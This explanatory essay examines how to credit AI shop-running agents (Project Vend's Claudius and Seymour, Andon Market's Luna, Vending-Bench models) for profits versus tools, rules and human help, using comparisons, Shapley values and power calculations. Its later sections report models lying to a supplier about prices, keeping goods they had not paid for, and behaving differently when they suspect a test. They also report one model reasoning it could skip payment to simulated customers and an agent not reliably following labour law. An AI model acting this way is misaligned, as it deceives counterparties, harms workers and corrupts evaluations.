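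Separate accounts for ordinary and negotiated sales would show how each contributed to the result. Suppose that in a month a vending machine makes $1 on each of 200 ordinary sales and loses $25 on each of 20 deals that customers talked its AI agent into. It loses $300 overall, despite making $200 from people who paid the listed price. The operator could then estimate the result at a site where fewer customers seek such deals. With two deals a month instead of 20, the machine would make $150 if ordinary sales stayed the same. They might not, because some people who paid the listed price may have come to the machine because their colleagues were joking about it.

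## Separating better models from better tools and rules

Operators also help an agent when they redesign the trial while it runs. Anthropic and Andon Labs did a lot of this in the second phase of Project Vend, and the office shop, which had lost money in the first phase, began to make a profit. An intervention log would not include most of that help, because an engineer who improves a tool isn't intervening in any particular sale.

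The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes weekly results from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Anthropic was more modest, writing that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared but joking that a cynic might object to opening new branches of a business that still couldn't reliably profit from its most popular items.

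### What changed, and when

Anthropic gives few dates for these changes. The key to its profit chart lists four events: new software for customer records, a second machine in San Francisco, and the openings in New York and London. It doesn't list either change of model. Other accounts give a few more dates, and the undated changes come last in the table.

| Change | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|
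| First round of better tools | By June 2025 | Made Claudius more reliable, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | By August 2025, probably | Replaced Sonnet 3.7 |
| Second agent as chief executive | Summer 2025 or earlier | Set targets and ruled on discounts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably after its release in late September 2025 | Replaced Sonnet 4.0 |
| New York and London sites | By November 2025 | Brought new customers |
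| Second San Francisco machine | Undated | Made room for more stock |
| Customer records | Undated | Let Claudius keep track of customers, suppliers and orders |
| Visible purchase costs | Undated | Made it harder to sell at a loss by accident |
| Web browser | Undated | Let Claudius compare prices and delivery times |
| Payment links | Undated | Let Claudius collect money before ordering |
| Required price and delivery checks | Undated | Stopped Claudius from quoting the first figure it thought of |
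| Merchandise agent | Undated | Took over T-shirts, hats and other branded goods |
| Laser etcher | Undated | Let Andon Labs put logos on tungsten cubes itself |

Anthropic's report leaves out another change, which Axel Backlund of Andon Labs described in Latent Space's *Reality*. A single agent had been jumping between ten or so Slack conversations at once and serving customers badly, so Andon Labs split it into parallel branches, one for each conversation, with some shared memory.

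The customers changed too, since Anthropic's staff had tired of pressing for discounts. A person still had to complete every purchase. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* adds that people reviewed Claudius's purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck. In the newsroom trial, however, Claudius could eventually make single purchases of up to $80 without approval, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*.

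### The chief executive's numbers

The second agent, Seymour Cash, had the job of pressuring Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Seymour banned sales at margins below 50%, set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, and got the amount still to earn wrong by $63.55. The 50% rule can't have covered everything the shop sold, because hats with the shop's name on them lost about 50%.

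After Seymour became Claudius's boss, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The first two figures alone would therefore give too favorable a view of Seymour. A 10% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it $20. The table applies Seymour's percentages to invented starting numbers, with every item priced at $20.

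| Concession | Before Seymour | After Seymour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
| Free items | 10, costing $200 | 5, costing $100 |
| Refunds | 10, costing $200 | 30, costing $600 |
| Store credits of $20 | 10, costing $200 | 20, costing $400 |
| Total revenue given up | $800 | $1,140 |

In this example, the shop gives up over 40% more revenue even though its boss cut discounts by 80%. The result depends on the starting amounts. The changes save money only if 80% of the original discounts plus half the original giveaways were worth more than the original store credits plus twice the original refunds. Anthropic published the percentages without the starting amounts, so outsiders can't work out whether the total rose or fell.

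They would also need to know how much the shop was selling. If sales had tripled, three times as many refunds would be the same rate as before, and discounts would have fallen further relative to sales than the drop in their number shows. A shop also owes some refunds, for example when an order never arrives, although Anthropic describes Seymour's refunds and credits as replacing discounts.

Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer and approved about eight times as many, so it refused about one in nine. This rate may understate Seymour's influence, because Claudius might have stopped asking for deals it expected Seymour to refuse.

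Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots, and neither saw a problem with the illegal onion contract. Backlund recalled that Seymour would start out strict, Claudius would explain a customer's difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. Some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". Backlund's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, suspected that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, whatever their prompts said, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out.

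Others have given Seymour more credit. CBS News presented the chief executive as the solution to the staff's scams, and Learning Library's machine-written summary of Anthropic's video credits the new hierarchy with turning the shop around. Anthropic's written report is better evidence because it includes the refunds and credits. The timing also weakens the case for crediting Seymour. In late August 2025, Andon Labs reported that one deployment had been running for months with a chief executive agent above two others. None of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then. That deployment was probably Anthropic's. If so, Seymour was in place during months of poor results before the steady profits began.

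### Why the profit chart can't settle it

The timing looks much better for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released it on 29 September 2025, and the steady profits began in October, so the new model may well have caused them. But Anthropic doesn't say when the shop switched, and several of the undated tools could have arrived in the same weeks. Staff were also losing interest in tricking Claudius at some point that autumn. A craze for tungsten cubes caused much of the losses in April and May, so some of the improvement may just be due to the craze ending.

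The chart also combines all the sites. Profits in November could include sales from machines that didn't exist in April, so the total could rise even if no machine was doing any better.

Even exact dates wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the changes affect each other. A browser, for example, is more useful to a model that can judge which suppliers are reliable. In a hypothetical case, an old model with old tools loses $50 a week. The old model would make $10 with new tools, a new model would lose $20 with the old tools, and the new model with the new tools makes $100. Replacing both raises the weekly result by $150. If the tools come first, they add $60 and the model adds $90. If the model comes first, it adds $30 and the tools add $120. Both ways of dividing the $150 are correct, and a chart of only the starting and final results fits either one.

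Anthropic judged from watching the shop that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering, so its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer. Customers noticed the prices, and one complained on Slack about having just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish.

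The Decoder concludes that structure drives profit more than raw intelligence. That is plausible, but testing it would require results for the old model under the new procedures, which Anthropic hasn't published. Backlund's later experience suggests that models matter too. By 2026 the agents were running on a newer Sonnet, and he said that Claudius quoted fewer prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict boss. Seymour had moved on to its own projects, such as a mystery box for customers, and left the daily requests to Claudius. Backlund gave no figures, and Andon Labs had probably changed other things by then.

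Credit for merchandise is hard to divide for the same reason. The second phase added Clothius, an agent that designs branded goods, and its stress balls sold well at a margin of over 40%. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly because its clearly separate role let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also made a profit on some tungsten cubes, but Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon Labs bought the laser etcher. If the etcher cost $3,000 and each cube made $20, for example, the shop would have to sell 150 cubes to pay for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's accounts included the cost of the etcher or who suggested buying it. If an agent worked out that etching in-house would pay for itself and asked for the machine, it would deserve much of the credit for the profit.

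### What staggered changes could have shown

The operators had sites in three cities, so they could have introduced each change at one site at a time. The table shows invented average weekly profits for three sites that adopt the price checks four weeks apart.

| Weeks | San Francisco | New York | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −$40 | −$20 | −$30 |
| 5 to 8 | $30, checks begin | −$20 | −$30 |
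| 9 to 12 | $30 | $40, checks begin | −$30 |
| 13 to 16 | $30 | $40 | $35, checks begin |

Each site improves when it gets the checks, while the sites still waiting don't change. Staff in each city are unlikely to have tired of haggling in that same order by chance. If all three sites had improved in week 5, a shared cause, such as a new model, would be more likely. The operators could also stagger the introduction of a new model, as long as they changed nothing else during those weeks.

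Real results would be much messier. One bad order of cubes can wipe out several weeks of profit, and three sites is a small sample. Claudius also ran all three, so its notes might carry a lesson from San Francisco to London before London got the new rule. The operators would need to keep each site's memory separate.

The sites opened at different times, which may already provide some useful evidence. New York and London had new customers who hadn't yet tired of teasing Claudius, but they may have opened with many of the better tools in place. If they made money from their first weeks, customer boredom can't be the main reason for the improvement, but early losses like San Francisco's would make that explanation more likely. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing the chart separately for each site.

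### Crediting the model and crediting the system

There is a good case for counting tools and procedures as part of the agent. Shopkeepers get credit for their results even though they use a till and a stock list, and a firm's checklists keep new employees from repeating old mistakes. Anthropic made the same comparison and called the procedures a kind of institutional memory. A company that wants an agent to run its vending machine would buy the whole system, so it mainly needs to know how well that system works. Taking the tools away would also be unfair to the model, since a human manager who couldn't look up what the stock had cost would sell some of it at a loss too.

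If someone says that Sonnet 4.5 can run a shop, a reader may expect it to manage with whatever tools another company has. The office shop gives little support for that, because people had spent months working out which tools and rules Claudius needed. Anthropic also thanked two people for sales advice, without saying whether the advice went to the engineers or to the agents.

The agents probably couldn't have designed the system themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that models were very bad at working out which tools they needed for a task. When asked to build a stock tracker, they tended to make a large, complicated system all at once instead of starting small and improving it. He expected this to change. If an agent noticed that it kept losing money and added a cost column on its own, it would deserve credit for that change.

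Andon Labs separates the two claims more carefully in its simulated vending business, where it gives every model the same simple tools. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's score is an average over five runs. A new model's higher score can't be due to better tools, although the founders admit that even a simple set-up might happen to suit one model more than another.

Public accounts of the real shop often don't separate improvements in the model from improvements in its tools and rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". He quotes Petersson as saying that the machine was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Six months in would have been the autumn of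 2025, when people were still reviewing the purchases. In December Anthropic wrote that the agents needed a great deal of human support, including help resolving trouble with customers. The agents later became more independent, and by 2026 they could buy things from Amazon themselves. Petersson may be right that a person couldn't run the machine much better, but the agent he was praising had benefited from a year of other people's improvements.

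### Tools built once and repairs that never stop

An operator's engineers can make lasting improvements or do recurring work, and the two look alike in a list of changes. Once they have built software that shows Claudius what its stock cost, the software keeps doing so without further work, and a hundred other shops could use it. But if they have to rewrite a prompt every time the agents make a new kind of mistake, they are doing part of the shop's weekly work, like the person who fills the fridge.

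Tools can take much less of the engineers' time than repairs. A tool that takes 20 hours to build averages under half an hour a week over the first year, and a second shop can use it with almost no extra work. Repairs that take two hours a week add up to 104 hours a year, and a second shop might double that. A simple way to tell whether a shop relies on good tools or on repairs is to ask whether it would carry on much as before or gradually get worse if the engineers went on holiday for a month.

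Project Vend needed both tools and human repairs. The record of purchase costs is clearly a tool. The "more aggressive prompting" that stopped Seymour from rambling all night about spiritual matters counts as a repair, at least until someone shows that the new prompt keeps working. An employee also persuaded Claudius that a vote on the chief executive's name had made him the actual chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back, while Petersson remembers the man resigning the next day, but in both accounts people resolved the problem rather than the agents.

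An engineer's repair can become a lasting part of the agents' tools. The agents used to see only people's names on Slack, which let somebody copy an Andon Labs employee's profile and get an agent to agree to the $5 laptops. Andon Labs found the flaw only after people had exploited it, but then changed what the agents could see, so no engineer had to watch for that trick again. If customers find a new trick every week, though, the shop still depends on its engineers, even if each fix is permanent. Counting the repairs each month would show whether that dependence was shrinking.

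Because Anthropic kept changing the design, the profitable weeks don't show how the shop would have done if left alone. An operator could find out by freezing the design for two months and logging every repair it had to make. If the profits continued with hardly any repairs, the operator could credit them to the system alone.

Moving an agent to new customers also tests whether the repairs have lasted. In 2026 Andon Labs set up an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a Fortune conference, and about 25 journalists sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that it refused a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that some of the old weaknesses had gone. But it also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Andon Labs had split Claudius into branches to handle that kind of overload. Either Vendo didn't have these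 branches, or they weren't enough to handle requests from so many journalists.

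## Estimating the agent's contribution with comparisons

To quantify an agent's contribution, an operator has to compare the trial with a changed version of it. The intervention log can help the operator choose what to change. If most of the money at stake was in purchases that staff refused, the operator could test what happens when staff refuse fewer. If the log is nearly empty and the shop makes money, it may be more useful to ask whether the shop needs an agent.

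| Comparison | What it isolates | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person runs the same shop | The agent's skill against a human's | A manager's wages | Customers who come to see an AI |
| A simple rule reorders stock and marks up prices | What the agent's judgement adds to arithmetic | Some programming | Special orders and complaints |
| The same helpers and audience get a plain donation page | What the agent adds to a campaign | Donations lost on the plain page | The audience that the agent built |
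| Software withholds or delays help at random | What the help is worth | Mistakes that nobody stops | Help given before the trial, such as tools |
| Another model takes over, with all else the same | What one model adds over another | Running both | What either adds over having no agent |

### A person or a rule in the agent's place

A human manager should work under the agent's conditions, with the same tools, staff and approval gate. Someone who can walk over to the fridge has an advantage unrelated to business judgement. The result also depends on who the operator hires, so two or three managers would be better than one.

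Customer behavior is harder to keep the same. If customers know that a person has taken over from the AI, they may lose their curiosity and stop playing pranks. The operator could tell them that the manager is sometimes a person and sometimes an AI, without saying which it is that week, but many would probably guess after a short chat.

A program that follows fixed rules costs less than a manager and can be hard to beat. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put five models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days and compared them with such a program. The program forecast demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocked each site weekly and kept the price changes that raised profit. Every model made money in all three of its runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program.

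The program, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each started with 40,000 yuan. The program finished with about 211,000, GPT-6.1 Sol with 309,000 on average and Sonnet with 103,000. Compared with the program, GPT-6.1 Sol contributed about 98,000 yuan. Sonnet left its owner about 108,000 yuan worse off than the program would have, although its profit alone would have suggested it was helping, since it more than doubled the starting money.

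A program like this also contains its designers' judgement, and it couldn't have found a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk or discussed a tungsten cube on Slack. In an office shop like Claudius's, it would be a fair comparison only for sales of ordinary snacks and drinks.

### The same audience with a plain page

In a fundraiser, the operator could send each visitor at random either to the agents' campaign or to a plain page with a description of the charity and a donate button. The difference in donations per visitor is what the campaign adds. Both pages should mention the AI experiment, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the agents' work with the effect of the novelty of an AI asking for money.

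This test would probably give the agents too little credit. A viewer who has followed them for weeks may have decided to donate before reaching either page. If that viewer lands on the plain page, the donation counts as one that would have come without the agents. The same applies to followers an agent attracted on Twitter.

### Help that arrives late at random

To estimate what help is worth, the operator can have software decide at random, each time someone is about to help the agent, whether to delay the help by a day. Suppose staff step in 40 times a month, and the mistakes cost an average of $2 when help is immediate and $12 when it is a day late. Prompt help then saves about $10 each time, or $400 a month, so a shop that makes $500 a month with prompt help would make about $100 if all of it came a day late.

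If staff help were not assigned at random, it would look less effective than it is, because staff tend to step in on days that are already going badly.

Some help is too important to delay, such as a warning that an order is illegal or that a worker's wages are late, so the experiment can estimate the value of routine help only.

Helpers may also behave differently once they know that the software delays some of their messages. Someone who expects half her advice to arrive late might save it for serious problems, send it earlier than usual, or find another way to reach the agent. It would help to hide from helpers which messages were delayed, though they could often guess from what the agent did next.

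Alibaba ran a much larger related experiment, which randomly assigned workers instead of single interventions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analyse the results for 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. One group supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, and took over when it had trouble. The other group handled every chat themselves. The simple chats were shorter with the agent, but customers rated them much lower.

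The supervisors sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution when the system handed them a customer who was already frustrated. A log that counts every takeover as one intervention would hide this difference. The supervisors also gave more attention to the harder chats, which the agent never touched, and a study of only the agent's own chats would miss this benefit of the agent. Alibaba had no group in which the agent worked unsupervised, so the experiment can't show how the agent would have done alone.

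Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, present a way to estimate an AI's contribution to single decisions. They randomize whether a person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. Researchers can then compare the person alone, the person with the AI and the AI alone, even though the AI never makes the final decision. They applied the method to a tool that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A shop could do the same with purchases if it recorded what the agent proposed to order before anyone commented. The method is less suited to a month of trading, because a bad order on Monday leaves less money to spend on Tuesday.

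### One model swapped for another

Anthropic came close to changing only the model in an experiment with its own staff. In *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them in four parallel markets on Slack. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The employees didn't know at first that they might get a smaller model, and they stayed out of the negotiations, so they couldn't make up for a weaker agent.

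VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* gives the results for the 69 employees. Opus agents closed about two more deals than Haiku agents, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The 186 deals totaled a little over $4,000, or about $22 each, so Opus's price advantage was roughly 12% on a typical item.

But a buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, so if everyone had used Opus, they couldn't all have gained that much. Swapping models in one shop or fundraiser has the same limitation if the better model mostly takes customers or donors from other shops or fundraisers.

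AI Digest tried the opposite swap in the Village, keeping the model and changing the scaffolding. Binksmith writes that a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 ran in different software for four months, and the organisers noticed no major difference. They could easily have missed a modest difference, because they had only one agent on each side and no measured score.

### Three ways to credit an agent with part of $2,000

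A hypothetical fundraising campaign shows why different comparisons give different estimates of the agent's contribution. The campaign has an agent, staff who help it, and an audience that already follows the project. Suppose we know how much each combination of the three would have raised.

| Who takes part | Money raised |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 |
| Agent | $40 |
| Staff | $0 |
| Audience | $200 |
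| Agent and staff | $60 |
| Agent and audience | $1,200 |
| Staff and audience | $700 |
| All three | $2,000 |

Without the agent, the full campaign would have raised $700, which is $1,300 less. The operator can use that difference to judge whether the agent was worth using. The agent raises $40 on its own, which is a measure of how well it can do without staff or a ready-made audience.

The $1,300 can't be the agent's share of the total. By the same calculation, removing the staff lowers the total by $800 and removing the audience lowers it by $1,940. The three amounts add up to $4,040, more than twice what the campaign raised.

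In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. One advantage, as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) explains, is that the contributors' values add up to the total.

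| Order of joining | Agent adds | Staff add | Audience adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, staff, audience | $40 | $20 | $1,940 |
| Agent, audience, staff | $40 | $800 | $1,160 |
| Staff, agent, audience | $60 | $0 | $1,940 |
| Staff, audience, agent | $1,300 | $0 | $700 |
| Audience, agent, staff | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Audience, staff, agent | $1,300 | $500 | $200 |
| Sum | $3,740 | $2,120 | $6,140 |
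| Sum divided by 6 | $623 | $353 | $1,023 |

In the second row, for example, the agent raises $40 alone. Adding the audience increases the total by $1,160 to $1,200, and then adding the staff increases it by $800 to $2,000. The three averages add up to $2,000 before rounding.

The agent's $623 is its share of the money if no order of joining deserves special treatment. Dividing the money this way would suit three partners sharing a prize, but the figure is little help in judging whether the agent can manage without staff. The most useful figure for that is probably $1,000, the difference between what the agent and audience raise together and what the audience would give anyway. An operator could estimate it with just two campaigns.

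Shapley values also depend on how we list the contributors. Suppose the staff are two people whose help is useless unless both take part. If we count them separately, they get $243 each, or $487 together, instead of the $353 they get as one contributor. The agent's share falls to $597, although nothing about the campaign has changed.

A share can be negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the method to teams of AI agents, gives negative values to agents that make the result worse. A viewer who only distracted the agents would also get a negative share.

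### What a real trial leaves blank

A real fundraiser normally provides only the last row of the table of combinations. Each extra contributor doubles the number of rows, so an agent and the seven kinds of help found in the office shop would make 256 combinations. Testing each for two weeks would take almost ten years, and some combinations would be pointless to test, such as a shop where nobody fills the fridge.

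Researchers who study teams of AI agents have the same problem and use shortcuts. *MACIE* (2025) estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) removes one agent at a time and records how much the result changes. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), removing one agent took less computation than approximating Shapley values, and teams that learned from the resulting scores did better. Software can repeat a task with one agent missing, but a shop can't repeat a month under the same conditions.

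Even a good estimate may not apply to another trial, because contributions often multiply rather than add. The money raised is the number of visitors multiplied by the share who give and the average gift. If an agent's appeals double the share who give, the agent adds $100 to a campaign that would have raised $100, and $1,000 to one that would have raised $1,000. In the invented campaign, the agent adds between $40 and $1,300, depending on who else takes part.

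Reporting how many times the total grew does not solve this, because the agent multiplies the audience's donations by six when there are no staff and by just under three when there are. The staff have already done some of what the agent would do, so there is less left for it to improve.

### How many weeks a modest effect would need

Earlier studies give little guidance on how large an effect to expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews several studies in which agents did better with human help than alone. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or contains no experiment. An operator should therefore plan for a modest effect, such as one manager selling 10% more than another.

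The sales records behind AutoVend show how hard it would be to detect an agent's effect on sales. Shi and colleagues had six months of data from 99 real vending machines, which each sold about 12 items a day. Based on their measure of sales variation, a machine with average sales would have a standard deviation of about 8 items a day. Good days also tend to follow good days, which makes weekly totals vary more. The machine would sell about 84 items a week, with a standard deviation of about 26.

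A common rule of thumb gives the number of weeks needed under each manager:

weeks = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. A 10% difference is 8.4 items a week, so each manager would need 16 × (26 ÷ 8.4)², or about 153 weeks. With one machine, the trial would take almost six years; with ten, it would take 31 weeks. Detecting a 20% difference would take about a year and a half with one machine, or eight weeks with ten.

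These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every machine spends equal time under both managers, no two machines share customers, and the stock one manager leaves behind doesn't affect the other's sales. Profit also varies more than sales. If the standard deviation of weekly profit were as large as the average profit, detecting a 10% difference would take 1,600 machine-weeks under each manager, or more than six years with ten machines.

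The Village's 2026 fundraiser was so small that, if donors decide independently, detecting a 20% rise in the number of donors would take about 25 campaigns of that size on each side of the comparison.

A trial in one shop also covers only one case, however long it runs. Six years in one office might prove that the agent beats a simple rule there, but the result could depend on that office, whose staff might have unusual tastes or a manager who sends the agent good ideas. Running the trial at ten sites for 31 weeks would give about as much data and also show whether the result holds elsewhere, and the model would be less out of date by the end.

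### A year of trading with nobody to step in

Simulation makes trials much easier to repeat and removes the people who could rescue the agent. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulation that Andon Labs built before the office shop, an agent starts with $500 and emails wholesalers. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, weather, day of the week and product range.

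The paper's human baseline is one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who played for five hours through a chat window and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

The person got through only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 on average. The extra days don't explain the gap in earnings, since Sonnet also gained more per day, about $14 compared with the person's $5. But a second person might have done much better or worse, so the comparison shows only that Sonnet usually beat one beginner.

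Vending-Bench 2 runs for a year and scores the final bank balance. Andon Labs used what it had learned from its real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The prompt tells the agent that the company it works for will provide no additional help.

The human reference point is also different. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. People who knew how the simulation worked calculated that figure as $206 a day for 302 days. A newcomer might earn far less, so a model could easily beat the beginner from the first version and still fall well short of $63,000.

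Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score by 15 November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table combines 新智元's figures with those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) and leaves out several models in the middle of the ranking.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
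| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The models all had the same tools, but small gaps between their scores are weak evidence that one model is better. GPT-6 Astra finished $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but Andon Labs gives Astra's score a margin of $1,074 either way. The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model, which was $810 a year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead to $381.

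### What simulation removes along with the helpers

A simulated shop leaves out the engineer who asks for a tungsten cube, the colleague who points out that an onion contract is illegal, and the tourists who buy a mug because an AI chose it. Removing these people makes the model's own contribution clearer, but it also removes part of the job, because a good shopkeeper notices what customers like and knows when to ask for advice. Vending-Bench 2 can't reward an agent for asking the operator a good question, since nobody will answer.

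The simulated customers are also only as realistic as the formula behind them. AutoVend's simulator came within 0.7% of real total sales in a test on 67 machines. But that test used normal prices, and Shi and colleagues didn't check how well it predicts customers' response to a price change. An agent that did well by raising prices might have found a weakness in the formula instead of a good strategy for a real shop.

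Dishonesty may also pay better in a simulation than in a real shop. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Real suppliers might send an invoice or stop delivering, and an operator's staff might step in first, so a real shop might not earn some of the money counted in these scores.

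Models sometimes realise they are being tested, which can raise or lower their results. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was part of the test. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of its low score. The older Claude Fable 5 became less careful. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quote it reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

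An operator could put one kind of helper back into a simulation by having another language model play an adviser, then running the same year with and without it. Some evidence suggests this can work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a study in which agents did better with a human partner, whether real or simulated. The simulated partnership also took more steps to finish the task because the two sides had trouble communicating. An adviser in a simulated shop would therefore need a limit on how long it could talk, or the agent might spend too much of the year talking to it.

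## Deciding which claims about autonomy a trial supports

The claim that an AI agent ran a shop might mean that it once ordered some stock, or that it could now start a business and support itself on the profits. The trials of 2025 and 2026 support the weaker versions of this claim well, but they offer hardly any support for the stronger ones. The table lists the versions from weakest to strongest.

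| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the trials supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did this once, with this help | A record of the steps and the helpers | Good evidence, from nearly every trial |
| The agent can do certain tasks | Many attempts, including the failures, without help on those tasks | Fair evidence for finding suppliers, holding interviews and building websites |
| The agent can run the business with a stated amount of help | Months of full accounts, a help log and a fixed design | Partial evidence, from the office shop in late 2025 |
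| The agent can run the business without help | The same, with nobody stepping in | None outside simulation |
| The agent can gain resources against resistance | Success against people who are trying to stop it | None outside simulation |

### From one event to a skill

A single event can show that something is possible. The AI Village's agents brought 23 people to a park in 2025, so agents of that time could organise a small event with human help. *My pitch for the AI Village* says they used the park because they had failed to book a venue in time. A partly fictional timeline in the same post mentions a human facilitator whom the agents recruited the day before. If this is true, the agents deserve credit for finding a host, but recruiting one so late might not work again.

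To claim that an agent has a skill, an operator needs many attempts and an honest count of the failures. The claim also has to name the task that those attempts tested. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, held about 20 job interviews, which is fair evidence that it can hold an interview. One worker told the reporter in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that her interview went smoothly, although it was jarring when Luna revealed near the end that it was an AI. There is less evidence about whether Luna can choose good staff. The shop has had only a few workers, and one of them was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

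An agent can also have all the skills a job needs and still do the job badly. Luna could write an attendance policy and could apply it when reminded, but for months it did nothing about the lateness. In Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes this as a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often fail to act without a direct prompt. A list of tasks an agent can do when asked would not show this problem.

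### Running a business with a stated amount of help

Someone who wants to show that an agent can run a business with limited help should set the limit beforehand. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a good example from November 2026. Its writer told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of the writer's time. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Because the request sets figures for both help and income, it will be easy to check whether the business succeeds, but a product and a marketing plan don't yet show that anyone will pay.

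Among the trials, the office shop comes closest to supporting this kind of claim, because it had profitable weeks. But Anthropic described the human help without saying how many hours it took.

Andon Market's accounts are incomplete in a different way. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade site's report, puts the shop's revenue over five months at about $20,000 and its AI bill at the same amount. The shop had a little over $60,000 left of its original $100,000, so, counting its revenue, it must have spent about $60,000. Rent would come to $37,500, which with the AI bill leaves only $2,500 for the stock, the painters and the wages. That is too little to cover them, so Andon Labs is probably paying at least one large cost from another account, and the fall in the shop's balance understates what it costs to run.

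Press reports have added to the confusion. In August, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* described the shop as "down $62,000". The shop had $61,186 left that month, so the figure was probably the money remaining rather than the money lost.

### Without help, and against resistance

Every shopkeeper relies on some help, so a fair test of an agent's independence would let it keep the help it finds, directs and pays for, but remove the operator's reminders, refusals and repairs. None of the real trials did this.

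This test would be hard to run responsibly in a shop with employees. Software at Andon Market continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when it breaks a rule, News Anyway reports. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched out for themselves. An operator shouldn't let an agent break the law to see whether it would notice. A vending machine with no employees would be a better place for the test, as long as the operator limited what the agent could spend.

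The trials provide even less evidence on whether an agent could gain resources when people try to stop it. Andon Labs and Anthropic gave the agents their starting money. The people who resisted the agents were mostly customers who wanted free goods, and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom they got them. In 2025, Andon Labs found that its agents often tried to expand into new markets but never refused to shut down and never tried to collect sensitive information from customers. That is useful evidence about what the agents attempted, but it doesn't show what they could have done.

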